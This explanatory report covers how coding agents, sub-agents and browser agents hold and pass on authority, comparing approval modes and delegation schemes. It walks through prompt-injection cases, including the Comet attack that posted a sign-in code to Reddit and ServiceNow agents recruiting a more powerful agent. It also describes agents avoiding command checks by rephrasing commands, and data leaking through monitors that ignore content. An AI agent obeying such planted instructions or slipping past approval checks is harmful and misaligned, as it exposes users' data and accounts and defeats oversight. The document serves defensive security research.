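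The figure of 76 is for Gemini CLI without custom rules. Users can allow particular shell commands in Plan mode, and they can do so by accident because, according to Google, a rule that names no modes also applies in Plan. For example, if a developer allows `npm test` to avoid prompts during normal work and the rule doesn't list any modes, the planning agent can also run the tests and anything else the project's test script starts.

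The restriction also ends with the planning stage. When Gemini CLI runs without a person present, it approves its own exit from Plan mode and switches to Yolo mode, where it carries out the plan without approval prompts. Chen and colleagues measured only interactive sessions.

### More reviewers in Gemini CLI

The other three modes of Gemini CLI differ in how often they require the user's approval. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that Default shows an approval dialog for each tool call. Auto-edit approves file edits automatically but still requires approval for shell commands, and Yolo approves everything automatically.

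All three agents can reach the same 552 outcomes. The user has to participate in 473 of them in Default, 382 in Auto-edit and 7 in Yolo. These labels are approximate, because Default can run a list of safe commands without a prompt, and Yolo still requires confirmation or input from the user for a few outcomes.

Gemini CLI can also send requests to a reviewing model called Conseca before asking the user. This adds a principal to almost every route. In Default mode, 473 outcomes then require the assistant, Conseca and the user together. Only 11 outcomes need no review, because the agent gets the information from the output of a validation step that runs before the review. Model review does not change which outcomes are reachable in any mode.

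Gemini's Default mode has a higher Authority Separation than Codex's Ask mode (1.857 against 1.467), but this does not make it safer. Gemini scores higher because it asks the user about many more kinds of action. Codex lets many commands run without review because a sandbox limits them, while the researchers tested Gemini CLI without a sandbox. People readily approve prompts, so Gemini's extra questions may protect them less than a sandbox with fewer questions would.

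### What sub-agents inherit

Adding an agent to a system can have two opposite effects. If the new agent can achieve an outcome on its own, the system has another holder of the same authority, which Chen and colleagues call authority replication. If the outcome now requires the new agent's participation, the result is authority separation.

An assistant that can delete a file on its own scores 1 for that outcome. If it starts a sub-agent that can also delete the file on its own, both score 1. If instead a reviewer must approve the deletion, and there is no way to bypass the reviewer, the assistant and the reviewer each score 1/2.

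Sub-agents in these products mostly have the same authority as the assistant that starts them. In Codex, both score the same, 0.764 in the two modes with approval and 1.000 with Full Access. An assistant that starts three sub-agents adds three more agents that can each delete the same file, without adding any check on the deletion. Assigning the task does not by itself make the main assistant a check, because a running sub-agent can act without another decision from the main assistant.

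The products' documentation helps explain the scores. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, sub-agents in Codex inherit the current sandbox policy. They can send approval requests to the user, and if nobody is available to answer, the action fails. By default, the main agent can start sub-agents, but those sub-agents cannot start more.

Developers can define sub-agents for Codex and mark one as read-only. However, when Codex starts a sub-agent, it reapplies the sandbox and approval choices that the user made during the session, even if the sub-agent's file sets different defaults. By that description, a user who switches the main session to full access may also widen the permissions of a sub-agent that was meant only to read.

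According to OpenCode's *Agents*, each sub-agent, by contrast, uses its own configured permissions, although the main agent's permissions determine which sub-agents it may start. A sub-agent can therefore have permissions its parent agent lacks, for example when a planning agent starts one with Build's settings.

Reading a `.env` file shows how this can remove a check. In the version that the researchers examined, the main agent needed the user's approval to open such a file with the file-reading tool. A sub-agent called Explore, meant for searching code, could open it with the same tool without asking. With that tool alone, the outcome required two principals if the main agent did the reading and one if it delegated the task. (On the full list the shell is also a route, so the main agent did not need the user either.)

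Explore could also use the shell, so it scored 0.896, the same as the main agent. OpenCode's example of a read-only reviewer denies both editing and shell commands. Denying only the editing tool would leave the same gap as in Plan mode.

Gemini CLI's sub-agents differ more from one another. Generalist inherits the main agent's tools and matches the main agent's score in every mode where the shell is available. Codebase Investigator can only read and search, and scores 0.115. CLI Help answers questions about the product and scores zero. The scores follow from each sub-agent's tools, so a sub-agent with few tools adds little authority.

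If a developer lists no tools in a custom sub-agent's definition, the sub-agent inherits all of the main session's tools, according to Google's *Subagents*. Developers can also write rules for a specific sub-agent by name. Google's example allows a sub-agent called `pr-creator` to upload code without asking. A main agent that had to ask before uploading could then delegate the upload to `pr-creator`, provided it was allowed to call that sub-agent.

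Claude Code is more restrictive with its built-in sub-agents, which Anthropic says inherit the main conversation's permissions with additional limits on tools. These limits reduce what a sub-agent can do but do not make it a reviewer, which would require the action to wait for the sub-agent's decision.

An assistant can keep starting sub-agents, so the number of possible groups may be unlimited. The researchers prove that a finite number of situations is enough to calculate the three measures. They sort principals into classes with the same rights, such as assistants and users. For each outcome, they need one situation with the smallest coalition overall and, for each class, one with the smallest coalition that includes a member of that class. With *k* classes, that is at most (*k* + 1) × 599 situations, or 1,797 for Codex in Ask mode, which has two classes. For Principal Authority, the proof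 also assumes that members of the same class have coalitions of the same sizes available to them. The theorem shows that a suitable set of situations exists, but the researchers still had to find the routes by studying each product.

### When a command check fails

The researchers found that an agent could avoid some of the command checks in Codex and OpenCode. The consequences depended on whether a sandbox still limited the command while it ran. They reported the findings privately to both projects on September 25, 2026, and left the complete working sequences out of the paper.

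The comparison covers eight outcomes that involve deleting files, five inside the agent's workspace and three outside it. The table shows which principals a deletion requires when the agent uses an ordinary command that the check recognizes, and when it avoids the check. In Codex's Auto configuration, Guardian replaces the user.

| Deletion | Ordinary command | Check avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask, inside the workspace | Assistant and user | Assistant |
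| Codex Ask, outside the workspace | Assistant and user | Assistant and user |
| OpenCode, outside the workspace | Agent and user | Agent |

Codex's command check is a form of request mediation, and its sandbox is a resource boundary. Even if the agent avoids the check, the sandbox prevents it from deleting files outside the workspace. To delete those files, the agent has to ask the user for permission to leave the sandbox.

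OpenCode has no sandbox, so a command that gets past its check runs with the rights of the developer's account. For twelve outcomes on the list, including some that copy, move or read files outside the workspace, OpenCode asked the user to approve the ordinary command, but the agent could avoid this step by phrasing its request in a form that the check did not recognize.

The failure in Codex can still cause harm inside a sandbox, since an agent could delete a day's uncommitted work from the workspace without approval. The project's commit history would be harder to destroy because, according to OpenAI, the default sandbox makes the `.git` folder read-only. The sandbox limits the damage to whatever is inside it, so how well it protects a developer depends on what they keep there.

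Developers can also write Codex rules that let commands starting with certain text run outside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that broad rules, such as one that covers every command starting with `python`, "often erase the very boundary Auto-review is meant to guard".

Some routes around a review are not security flaws. In Codex, some ordinary commands required review only because the program used a cache or temporary folder outside the permitted area. The agent could get the same result another way, inside the sandbox and without approval. Someone who tested only the first command would have wrongly counted the reviewer as necessary.

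### What Codex's read-only reviewer can change

Guardian is itself an agent with shell access. OpenAI says it can run read-only checks when it needs more context, which it rarely does. Chen and colleagues found 134 outcomes it could reach alone, 27 of which involve changing something other than a file.

Guardian's read-only profile restricts its access to files, but does not cover some other things a running program can affect, such as a terminal's state, memory shared between programs, or a connection that is already open. In one test, Guardian cancelled uncommitted database changes through an existing connection, without writing to a file or opening a new network connection.

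Many of the 27 changes are minor, and 18 only affect a shell session. The assistant could already achieve all 27 alone, so Guardian does not extend what Codex can do in these cases. Guardian checks the assistant but also holds some of the same authority. Its score counts both roles, with outcomes it reaches as a reviewer given half weight. It reaches 134 outcomes alone and 279 as a reviewer, so its score is (134 + 279/2) / 599, or 0.457.

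### Limits of the measurements

The researchers could have missed routes. Finding another route can only add to the outcomes within reach, so System Authority is a lower bound. (Models that draw grants as a graph usually give an upper bound instead.) The number of principals each outcome requires is an upper bound, since someone may find a route that needs fewer.

The average across outcomes is less predictable. OpenCode's Authority Separation is exactly 1, because one agent can achieve every outcome that OpenCode reaches. If someone found a way to achieve one of the other 62 outcomes with the user's approval, the average would rise slightly, even though OpenCode could then do more.

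All 599 outcomes count equally, so changing a setting in a shell session has the same weight as deploying software or reading a password file. The totals therefore depend partly on how finely the researchers divided each kind of action. A list with fewer shell settings would give Guardian a lower score. Chen and colleagues present equal weighting as a convention and allow other weights. A company that cared mainly about customer data could give more weight to outcomes involving that data, and might then rank the configurations differently.

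The formulas also count every reviewer as a full participant, however carefully it reviews. Codex's Ask and Auto configurations have the same Authority Separation, whether the second principal is an attentive developer, a developer who approves everything, or a model. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of requests and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Most requests may well be harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that the model reviews badly. But Ask and Auto differ a great deal in practice, and the score does not measure that difference.

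The measurements also don't show how often an agent uses each route. In Ask and Auto, 47% of the reachable outcomes require a reviewer. In an example from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions (7.2%) went to the reviewer, because most everyday work stayed inside the sandbox. The percentages can differ this much because the list counts a rare action the same as one an agent performs hundreds of times a day.

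The results apply to the August 2026 versions of the products, and at least one relevant default has since changed. In July, OpenCode's documentation described Build as asking for approval before accessing anything outside the workspace. By November, OpenCode listed such access as allowed by default, so an agent with the default settings no longer has a check to avoid. Antigravity CLI replaced Gemini CLI for unpaid and Google One users on June 18, according to Google's *Gemini CLI planning tools*.

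Individual installations differ too. The researchers tested OpenCode and Gemini CLI without any approvals saved from earlier sessions, and Gemini CLI without custom rules. If a developer has chosen "always allow" for several commands, the agent may be able to reach more outcomes without the user. Someone could measure that installation against the same list of outcomes, but they would have to search for the routes again.

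## Passing a task to a sub-agent

Sub-agents in coding products mostly copy the rights of the agent that starts them. In other systems, a sub-agent may have its own credentials, and a task can gain rights when one agent passes it to another. Surapani and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a request to summarize invoices ends in a payment.

1. A user authorizes an orchestrator, an agent that divides work among other agents, to summarize the invoices in an inbox.
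2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text.
3. The text asks for a side effect, such as forwarding data or starting a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the limit that the task was read-only.
5. The payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service authenticates the caller but has no way to detect that a message in the inbox caused the request.

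The read-only limit existed only in the user's request to the orchestrator, so no later party could apply it. Nobody stole or forged a credential, and the finance sub-agent may well pay approved invoices every day.

| Party | What it could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| User | The original request and the finished summary | What the orchestrator asked the finance sub-agent to do |
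| Orchestrator | The user's request and the text of the message | Reliably, which of the two an instruction came from |
| Finance sub-agent | That the request came from the orchestrator | That the user had asked only for a summary |
| Payment tool | The credential and the details of the payment | Why anyone wanted the payment |
| Payment service | That the credential allows payments | Which requests led to this one |

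Surapani and colleagues compare six places where a system could check such a request and find the same trade-off throughout. A check close to the model has more information about the task, but an agent may be able to avoid it. A check at the payment service is hard to avoid but often has only the name of the credential's holder.

One remedy is to send the limits along with the task. Someone first has to turn a request such as "summarize these invoices" into limits that a program can check. Surapani and colleagues call the result an authorization envelope, which lists the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how many times agents may pass the task on.

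### Recruiting a more powerful agent in ServiceNow

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle help-desk tickets and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share work even if no one has put them in the same workflow. The security company AppOmni tested what this allows, and The Hacker News (2025) reported the results in November.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, made two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents available to an administrator. One categorized tickets and could read them. The other could read, create and update records. Costello also set up a user who could create tickets but not read other people's.

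The administrator had the first agent process a ticket that this user had written. Text in the ticket led that agent to recruit the second agent, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's ticket, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address.

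By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of the person who starts them. Checking those rights would not have helped here, because an administrator is allowed to read and change both tickets. The recruited agent needed a limit based on the task, which was to categorize one ticket.

Three defaults made the recruitment possible: the available language models supported agent discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each published agent was discoverable. ServiceNow clarified its documentation and told AppOmni that the behaviour was intentional. The AI Agent Index, which MIT hosts, classes the finding as risk research rather than an incident.

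AppOmni advises companies to put agents on separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. This reduces the number of agents that an injected instruction can reach, though agents on the same team can still misuse one another. AppOmni also advises companies to require a person's approval for tools that change records or send email, and to check that nobody has turned on the setting that overrides this supervision. It also recommends continuous monitoring, which it sells.

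### The intersection of every link's rights

Attenuation applies such limits automatically. Since no agent can pass on more than it has, an agent at the end of a chain has at most the intersection of every link's rights, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds that no delegation may outlast its parent, so the earliest expiry time applies to the whole chain. With *R*ᵢ for the rights that link *i* would allow by itself and *t*ᵢ for its expiry time:

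*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

*t* = min(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose the invoice task passes through three links.

| Link | Rights the link would allow by itself | Its expiry | Rights after this link | Expiry after this link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | Read invoices, read supplier list | 17:00 | Read invoices, read supplier list | 17:00 |
| Orchestrator to finance sub-agent | Read invoices, read supplier list, pay invoices | 18:00 | Read invoices, read supplier list | 17:00 |
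| Finance sub-agent to bookkeeping sub-agent | Read invoices, pay invoices | 16:30 | Read invoices | 16:30 |

Two of the three links would allow payments, but the user's grant does not, so neither sub-agent can pay anything for this task. The 18:00 expiry has no effect because the user's grant ends an hour earlier.

In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the system, rather than the delegating agent, calculates the overlap between the previous scope and the receiving agent's role, because an agent that has read an injection might give its helper too much access. A system can also refuse any grant that is wider than its parent grant. In the example, the orchestrator would then get an error at the second link instead of a reduced grant with no warning.

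*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves by induction that delegation under this rule cannot increase anyone's rights. Because each grant is no wider than its parent, none is wider than the first. The proof assumes that a trusted checkpoint verifies every link. The paper also reports that another project, cA2A, ran such checks on 5,400 generated chains, at about 0.22 milliseconds per link.

The rule is harder to apply when rights are not simple sets. Reading one customer's case is narrower than reading all support records, but a program can determine this only if someone has defined how the two compare. Spending limits need another rule. If an orchestrator with $100 left gives two sub-agents a limit of $100 each, neither limit exceeds the orchestrator's, but together the sub-agents can spend $200. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires the combined limits of sub-agents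 working at the same time not to exceed what the parent agent has left.

Attenuation rules out the confused deputy only for rights that a program uses for its caller, though *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* states this without the restriction. Hardy's compiler also needed its own right to write its statistics file, and intersecting its rights with the user's would have removed that right. A narrowed grant also protects nobody if the finance sub-agent keeps its own payment credential and the payment service accepts it.

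When a task requires a payment, the orchestrator cannot pass on a right to pay that it lacks. The system has to obtain a new grant from someone entitled to give it.

### What OAuth token exchange records

Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing a password. The application receives a token and presents it with each request. When a service has to call another service, it can trade the token it received for a new one. The internet standard RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020), defines this trade.

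The new token can be used for impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, the service that receives the token cannot distinguish the caller from the user. With delegation, the token lists the user as its subject and the party acting for the user in a field called `act`, for "actor".

Each `act` field can contain another, so a token can record a chain of actors. If the finance sub-agent exchanged a token it had received from the orchestrator, the new token could name the user as subject, the finance sub-agent as current actor, and the orchestrator as an earlier actor.

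The standard tells services to consider only the token's main fields and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Earlier actors, including the one in that last entry, are "informational only". Investigators can use them to reconstruct events afterwards, but a payment service that follows the standard cannot refuse a payment on the grounds that the request passed through an agent that reads strangers' email.

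RFC 8693 allows the authorization server, which issues the tokens, to give the new token a narrower scope and an earlier expiry than the old one, but does not require it to. The two tokens are not linked after the exchange, so revoking the old one need not revoke the new one. A sub-agent may therefore be able to continue after the user has cancelled the task.

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking these chains. The June draft gives each workflow a fixed identifier, and in its stricter versions every actor signs its own step. If the deployment discloses the full chain, a service whose decisions depend on the path can then receive verifiable evidence of it. The draft is work in progress, and it leaves others to decide whether a correctly recorded request is safe to carry out.

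### Narrowing a macaroon offline

Token exchange requires a call to the authorization server for each new token. *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper, describes a token whose permissions any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of conditions called caveats, and a signature. A caveat might restrict the token to one folder or set an expiry time.

The signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Without the key, nobody can produce the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the key. The service that issues the macaroon has a secret key *K*. It signs the identifier, then uses each signature as the key for signing the next caveat:

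*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, caveat 1)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, caveat 2)

Suppose the orchestrator has a macaroon for the invoice mailbox with one caveat, "until 17:00", and the signature *s*₁. To give a sub-agent access only to October's invoices, it adds that limit as a second caveat and calculates a new signature, *s*₂. It then passes on the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₁.

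The sub-agent can add a third caveat in the same way. It cannot remove the second, because it would then have to present *s*₁, which it does not have and cannot calculate from *s*₂. When the mail service receives the macaroon, it starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the result with the macaroon's signature. It then checks that the request satisfies every caveat, so adding one can only reduce what the macaroon allows. If several caveats set expiry times, the earliest applies, as Madden (2024) explains in slides on using macaroons with OAuth.

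The orchestrator still has its original macaroon, so it must not pass on that one by mistake. The service also has to be able to interpret the caveats. It can check a date or a folder, but a mail service has no way to test a caveat such as "only for summarizing". Macaroons have no formal standard, which Madden lists among the reasons not to use them.

### Purpose, labels and destinations in DelegateGuard

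*DelegateGuard* applies attenuation to agents and tests it against attacks. Its monitor runs outside the language model and checks each action that moves data, including tool calls, messages between agents, writes to shared memory and requests to create another delegate.

A grant in DelegateGuard names its holder and a purpose. It also limits the kinds of data the holder may move (its labels), the operations and destinations allowed, and how many more times agents may pass the task on. A program called the adapter creates the first grant from the user's task. A later grant may narrow any of these limits but not widen them, and the number of remaining hand-offs must fall each time. Cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that descends from it. The prototype omits expiry times.

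In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator gives the formatting to a worker. The contract contains an instruction for the worker to send confidential terms to an outside address. The worker's grant allows only one destination, the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks anything sent to the outside address and still lets the summary through.

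The researchers built five office workflows: email triage, calendar scheduling, contract summaries, code review and customer follow-up. They placed injected instructions in tool outputs, shared memory or messages between agents. The instructions were to commit one of three violations: send data outside, create a delegate with wider rights, or continue after cancellation. The monitor blocked all 45 resulting attacks. This mainly confirms that the code follows its rules, because the rules forbid all three violations.

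Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases. Both are far behind current models, so these rates are a poor guide to today's agents. But the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model. In one multi-turn run, the monitor refused to let Qwen send data to a forbidden address, and refused again when Qwen retried with the same data and address.

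The researchers also ran complete workflows, with and without attacks, and compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives. One, an allowlist, permits any action whose destination is on a fixed list. Another, a label-flow monitor, checks whether data with a given label may go to a given destination. A third, an output monitor, blocks any message that contains a planted secret.

| Treatment | Attacks that leaked data | Legitimate tasks completed |
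|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 73% | 100% |
| Allowlist | 20% | 100% |
| Label-flow monitor | 20% | 100% |
| Output monitor | 0% | 20% |
| DelegateGuard | 20% | 100% |

By this measure, DelegateGuard is no better than a plain allowlist of destinations. But in ten separate tests, it refused actions that the allowlist permitted. In five of them, a worker tried to continue after the user had cancelled the task. In the other five, a worker tried to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination.

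DelegateGuard's remaining 20% leak rate came entirely from code review, the only workflow with a publicly visible destination. Every attack on that workflow leaked data and none on the other four did, so the rate depends on which workflows the researchers chose. If two of the five had had public destinations, it would probably have been 40%.

The results also depend on the first grant. When the adapter added one unnecessary outside destination "for convenience", 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, because the monitor enforced the bad grant exactly as written. Some other mistakes had the opposite effect, such as a missing operation, which blocked every legitimate task. The check takes one or two microseconds, so the main burden is writing good grants.

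### Leaks through an allowed destination

In the code-review workflow, an agent has access to details of a security flaw that the company has not yet announced, and its job is to post a review comment in a public repository. The comment could ask a developer to check the length of an input, or it could contain the full description of the flaw. Both comments have the same author, purpose, data label, operation and destination. DelegateGuard compares only these properties and the history of the grant, so it has to treat the two comments alike.

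Proposition 1 of *DelegateGuard* generalizes this to any monitor that ignores the content and the amount of data in a message. If a permitted destination is visible to outsiders, such a monitor will allow some run in which an agent sends a secret there. The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits and replaces its content with the secret, keeping everything else the same. The monitor receives the same inputs as before, so it permits the secret too, and an outsider can read it.

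The argument has the same form and limit as the lemma about the two `npm run build` scripts. It does not apply to a monitor that reads the message. It proves only that the monitor would not stop agents from leaking something, and does not predict how often they will.

The researchers tested the boundary on three more workflows with publicly visible destinations, where 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. When they treated every legitimate destination as internal, the leaks fell to zero. The limits on rights worked the same way in both cases, and the only difference was whether outsiders could see the destination.

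A company could remove the public destination, but then the agent could no longer post reviews. The company could have a person or a trusted program decide what to release, or it could filter the content. The output monitor stopped every leak, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks because they had to carry confidential data to the user or to an internal record. The monitor only searched for a planted secret, so its result is weak evidence of how well a more careful filter would work.

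### Tracking where data came from

Another approach records where each piece of data came from and uses that origin to decide where the data may go. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025). According to *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026), CaMeL uses the user's request to determine the steps of a task and how data moves between them. It then confines the agent to that plan and tags the data.

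For the invoice task, such a plan would have steps to find the messages, extract the amounts and write a summary. False amounts in a message could make the summary wrong, but a message could not cause a payment, because the plan has no step for one.

If the user asks the agent to pay the invoices, the plan must include payments, and an outsider could try to change the account number. A company could use the tags to require that account numbers come from its own supplier list, and the system would refuse a number that came from an email. A limit on the agent's rights alone would allow the payment, since the agent is permitted to pay invoices.

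Tags also address one weakness in the DelegateGuard tests. In DelegateGuard's design, trusted connectors label the data, but in the hardest tests the worker itself declared which labels an action involved. The worker could post the confidential description and declare that the comment contained nothing confidential. If the system carries tags from the original report into everything an agent derives from it, a false declaration has no effect.

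This does not fully solve the code-review problem. Almost any useful comment about the flaw depends on the confidential report and so inherits its tag. Blocking all such comments would prevent the review, but allowing them would let an agent post the whole report, so someone still has to decide which derived information may become public.

In August 2026, Dantuluri and Sundi discussed CaMeL as related research, along with FIDES, which labels data for confidentiality and integrity. They regard these methods as a complement to attenuation, or limiting an agent's rights, because tracking data limits what can influence an action, while attenuation limits the damage an agent can do once an attacker controls it. None of the three agent frameworks they examined confines agents by default, so developers who want CaMeL's protection have to add it themselves.

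### What common frameworks leave to the developer

Dantuluri and Sundi assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the surrounding system keeps the agent within the authority it was given. They examine three agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorization rules of MCP.

The researchers set eight requirements, and the three frameworks met none of them by default. If an injection led an agent to call a tool outside its task, the call went through. The frameworks do not claim to control access, so this is not a defect, but developers have to add access control themselves. The evidence is stronger for LangGraph, where the researchers ran a scripted agent, than for CrewAI and AutoGen, whose code they only inspected. An independent audit by D. Mellafe Zuvic, which they cite, reached the same conclusion about LangGraph.

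MCP did better because its authorization rules build on OAuth. The table gives Dantuluri and Sundi's ratings for MCP and for the two kinds of token described above.

| Requirement | MCP | Token exchange | Macaroons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every right traceable to a person's grant | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Rights can only narrow at each step | No | Partly | Yes |
| A stolen token does not work elsewhere | Partly | No | Partly |
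| Tokens expire soon | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Keys change automatically | Partly or no | No | No |
| Cancellation takes effect promptly | Partly or no | No | Partly |
| A complete log that resists tampering | Partly or no | Partly | No |
| Decisions made outside the model | Partly | No | Yes |

The researchers based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications. The paper rates MCP twice, and the two ratings differ in the three rows marked "partly or no". Under both ratings, MCP does not narrow rights at each step. Many MCP servers do not meet even the specification. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote servers in which over 40% offered tools without authentication.

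The researchers compared nine standards and found that none met all eight requirements. Because the standards have different gaps, they combined several in a broker of about 160 lines of code. The broker issues a new, narrower token at each step, ties it to the agent that receives it, and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations with the broker, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions. With one broad token shared by all agents, it could reach all 8,100 actions in the simulated environment.

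The 8,100 and the 1.5 both follow from the set-up, because the researchers chose the size of the environment and gave each sub-agent a very small task. The more useful finding is that how much a compromised sub-agent could reach depended on its task and did not grow with the environment. The experiment did not use a live model, and the researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

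They also report that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks, but it blocks only those that need a right outside the sub-agent's grant. If the grant includes posting public comments, a broker that checks only rights will still permit a comment that contains a secret, as Proposition 1 implies.

### Requiring a chain and a scope

Most companies already have rules about which employees may open which files. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, propose adding agents to those rules without rewriting them. Their system stores relationships as a graph, such as "Alice may view this folder" and "Alice has delegated to this agent". An agent may view a folder only if it is in two groups:

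agents that may view the folder = agents active in its scope ∩ agents with a delegation chain from a person who may view it

A scope is an area of work, such as a department or project, and an agent is active in it while it has an open session there. If a delegation expires or a session ends, the agent leaves one of the groups and loses access at the next check. The system checks the current graph for every request, whereas an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once the server issues it.

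In their example, Alice may read a project's design documents and change its code. She delegates to a planning agent, which delegates reading to one sub-agent and code changes to another. A design document contains an injected instruction to push the code to production. The reading sub-agent may follow the instruction, but the system refuses the push because that sub-agent was delegated only reading. This protection depends on every request passing through the check. The planning agent could still ask the coding sub-agent to make the change, and the system would then check that sub-agent's own chain of delegations.

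Ibrahim and Li prove that the addition leaves employees' access unchanged. They also prove that the system lets an agent do something only if some person has that permission, a valid delegation chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is active in a suitable scope. In tests with up to about 786,000 stored relationships, half of all checks took less than 7 milliseconds. Average times in the largest tests were about twice those of the same system without agents, because a minority of checks were much slower.

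The theorem guarantees less than attenuation does, because it does not require each link in the chain to have passed on the specific right the agent uses. In the invoice case, suppose the user is allowed to pay invoices. A chain leads from the user through the orchestrator to the finance sub-agent, which is active in the finance department's scope. The payment meets all three conditions, although the user asked only for a summary. The delegation itself has to carry a read-only condition to prevent the payment. Ibrahim and Li's system can store such conditions, but each organization has to define which limits count as narrower than others.

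## A browser agent inside the user's logged-in sessions

Unlike a delegation chain, permission to use someone's browser does not list the rights being passed on. The agent is allowed to open pages, click and type, and what it can do that way depends on which sites the user has signed in to. In a newly installed browser, it may be able to do little more than read public pages. If the user has signed in to webmail, a bank and an employer's payroll system, the same permission lets the agent use all three.

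### Session cookies

When a person signs in to a website, the site stores a short piece of text, called a session cookie, in the browser. The browser sends the cookie with later requests to that site, and the site treats a request with a valid cookie as coming from that person. The cookie is therefore a form of ambient authority, like the license Tymshare gave its compiler.

An agent in the user's browser sends its requests with the user's cookies. Google warns in its help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* that Chrome's built-in agent can use every site the user can, including those where the user is signed in. Anthropic's extension for Chrome works similarly. Researchers at the security company Zenity Labs found that it always stays signed in and that users cannot turn this off, according to Hackread's *Researchers Warn of Data Exposure Risks in Claude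 Chrome Extension*.

The agent's authority can also grow without anyone changing its permissions. Once the user signs in to a pharmacy's website, for example, the agent can see their prescriptions.

Web developers have long dealt with a similar confused deputy. In cross-site request forgery, a page on one site makes the browser send a request to another site, and the browser attaches the user's cookie. Services usually defend against this by accepting only requests that come from their own forms. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) points out that this defense doesn't stop an agent, because the agent opens the service's real form and submits it, just as the user would.

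### The same-origin policy

Browsers keep sites apart with a rule called the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as http or https), host name and port number.

origin = (scheme, host, port)

A script on one page may read data from another page only if all three parts match. Without this rule, a malicious page in one tab could read a bank statement in another. A company's webmail and calendar have different origins if they use different host names, even if the same password opens both.

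A person can still copy text from one site and paste it into another. An agent can do the same without anyone deciding on each transfer. The text of a page it reads stays in its history, and it may later type that text into a page with a different origin. The browser does not block this because no script has read across origins. The agent might reveal private data from the first site on the second, or follow an instruction from the first site by acting on the second.

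*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often private data leaks this way. The researchers made imitation pages for ten kinds of private site, such as banking, email and pharmacies, and for five places to post text, such as Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first handled a private detail on one page. It then got an ordinary task on another page, where an attacker had planted an instruction to reveal that detail. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the detail the attacker wanted.

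Perplexity's Comet browser leaked the detail in 92 of 150 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's Atlas browser, running GPT-5.5, leaked it in 99 of 150. Leaks were most common on Google Forms (87 of 90 runs), where the attacker controlled the whole page. The researchers saw no leaks between separate pages when no instruction was planted.

An agent can also leak data without an attacker if one page is embedded in another. The researchers asked BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, to summarize everything on a page that had another page embedded in it, and to write the summary into a text box on the outer page. The agent copied data from the embedded page into the text box every time.

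In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven browsers with AI features early that year. They carried out a complete data theft in Atlas and found that the agents in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had enough access for the same theft if a prompt injection succeeded. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection. Brave, Edge and Firefox gave their assistants less access to pages, which made them safer but less useful.

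### Comet in 2025

In the best-known early case, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found in July 2025 that the Comet browser sent a web page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* describes a demonstration in which a user asked for a summary of a Reddit post and a comment on the page contained hidden instructions.

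The user had asked the agent only to summarize one page. The agent read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and had Perplexity send a one-time sign-in code. It found the code in Gmail and posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account. Gmail showed the message and Reddit accepted the reply because the user was signed in to both.

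Perplexity made a first fix two days after Brave's report of July 25, but Brave found it incomplete. A later fix appeared to work on August 13. Brave published the details on August 20 and later added that further tests had shown the problem was not fully solved. Perplexity later told CNET that it had patched the flaw, according to SQ Magazine.

In October, Brave published another way to get instructions into Comet, by hiding them in an image as text too faint for a person to notice, PPC Land reported. Blocking one method leaves the agent's access unchanged, so an attacker who finds another method can still use that access.

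### Claude for Chrome in 2026

Anthropic first offered its Chrome extension as an invite-only preview in August 2025. Two days earlier, the software developer Simon Willison had predicted that no agentic browser extension could be built safely, as he recalled in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025). The best-documented problems of 2026 came from other extensions in the same browser.

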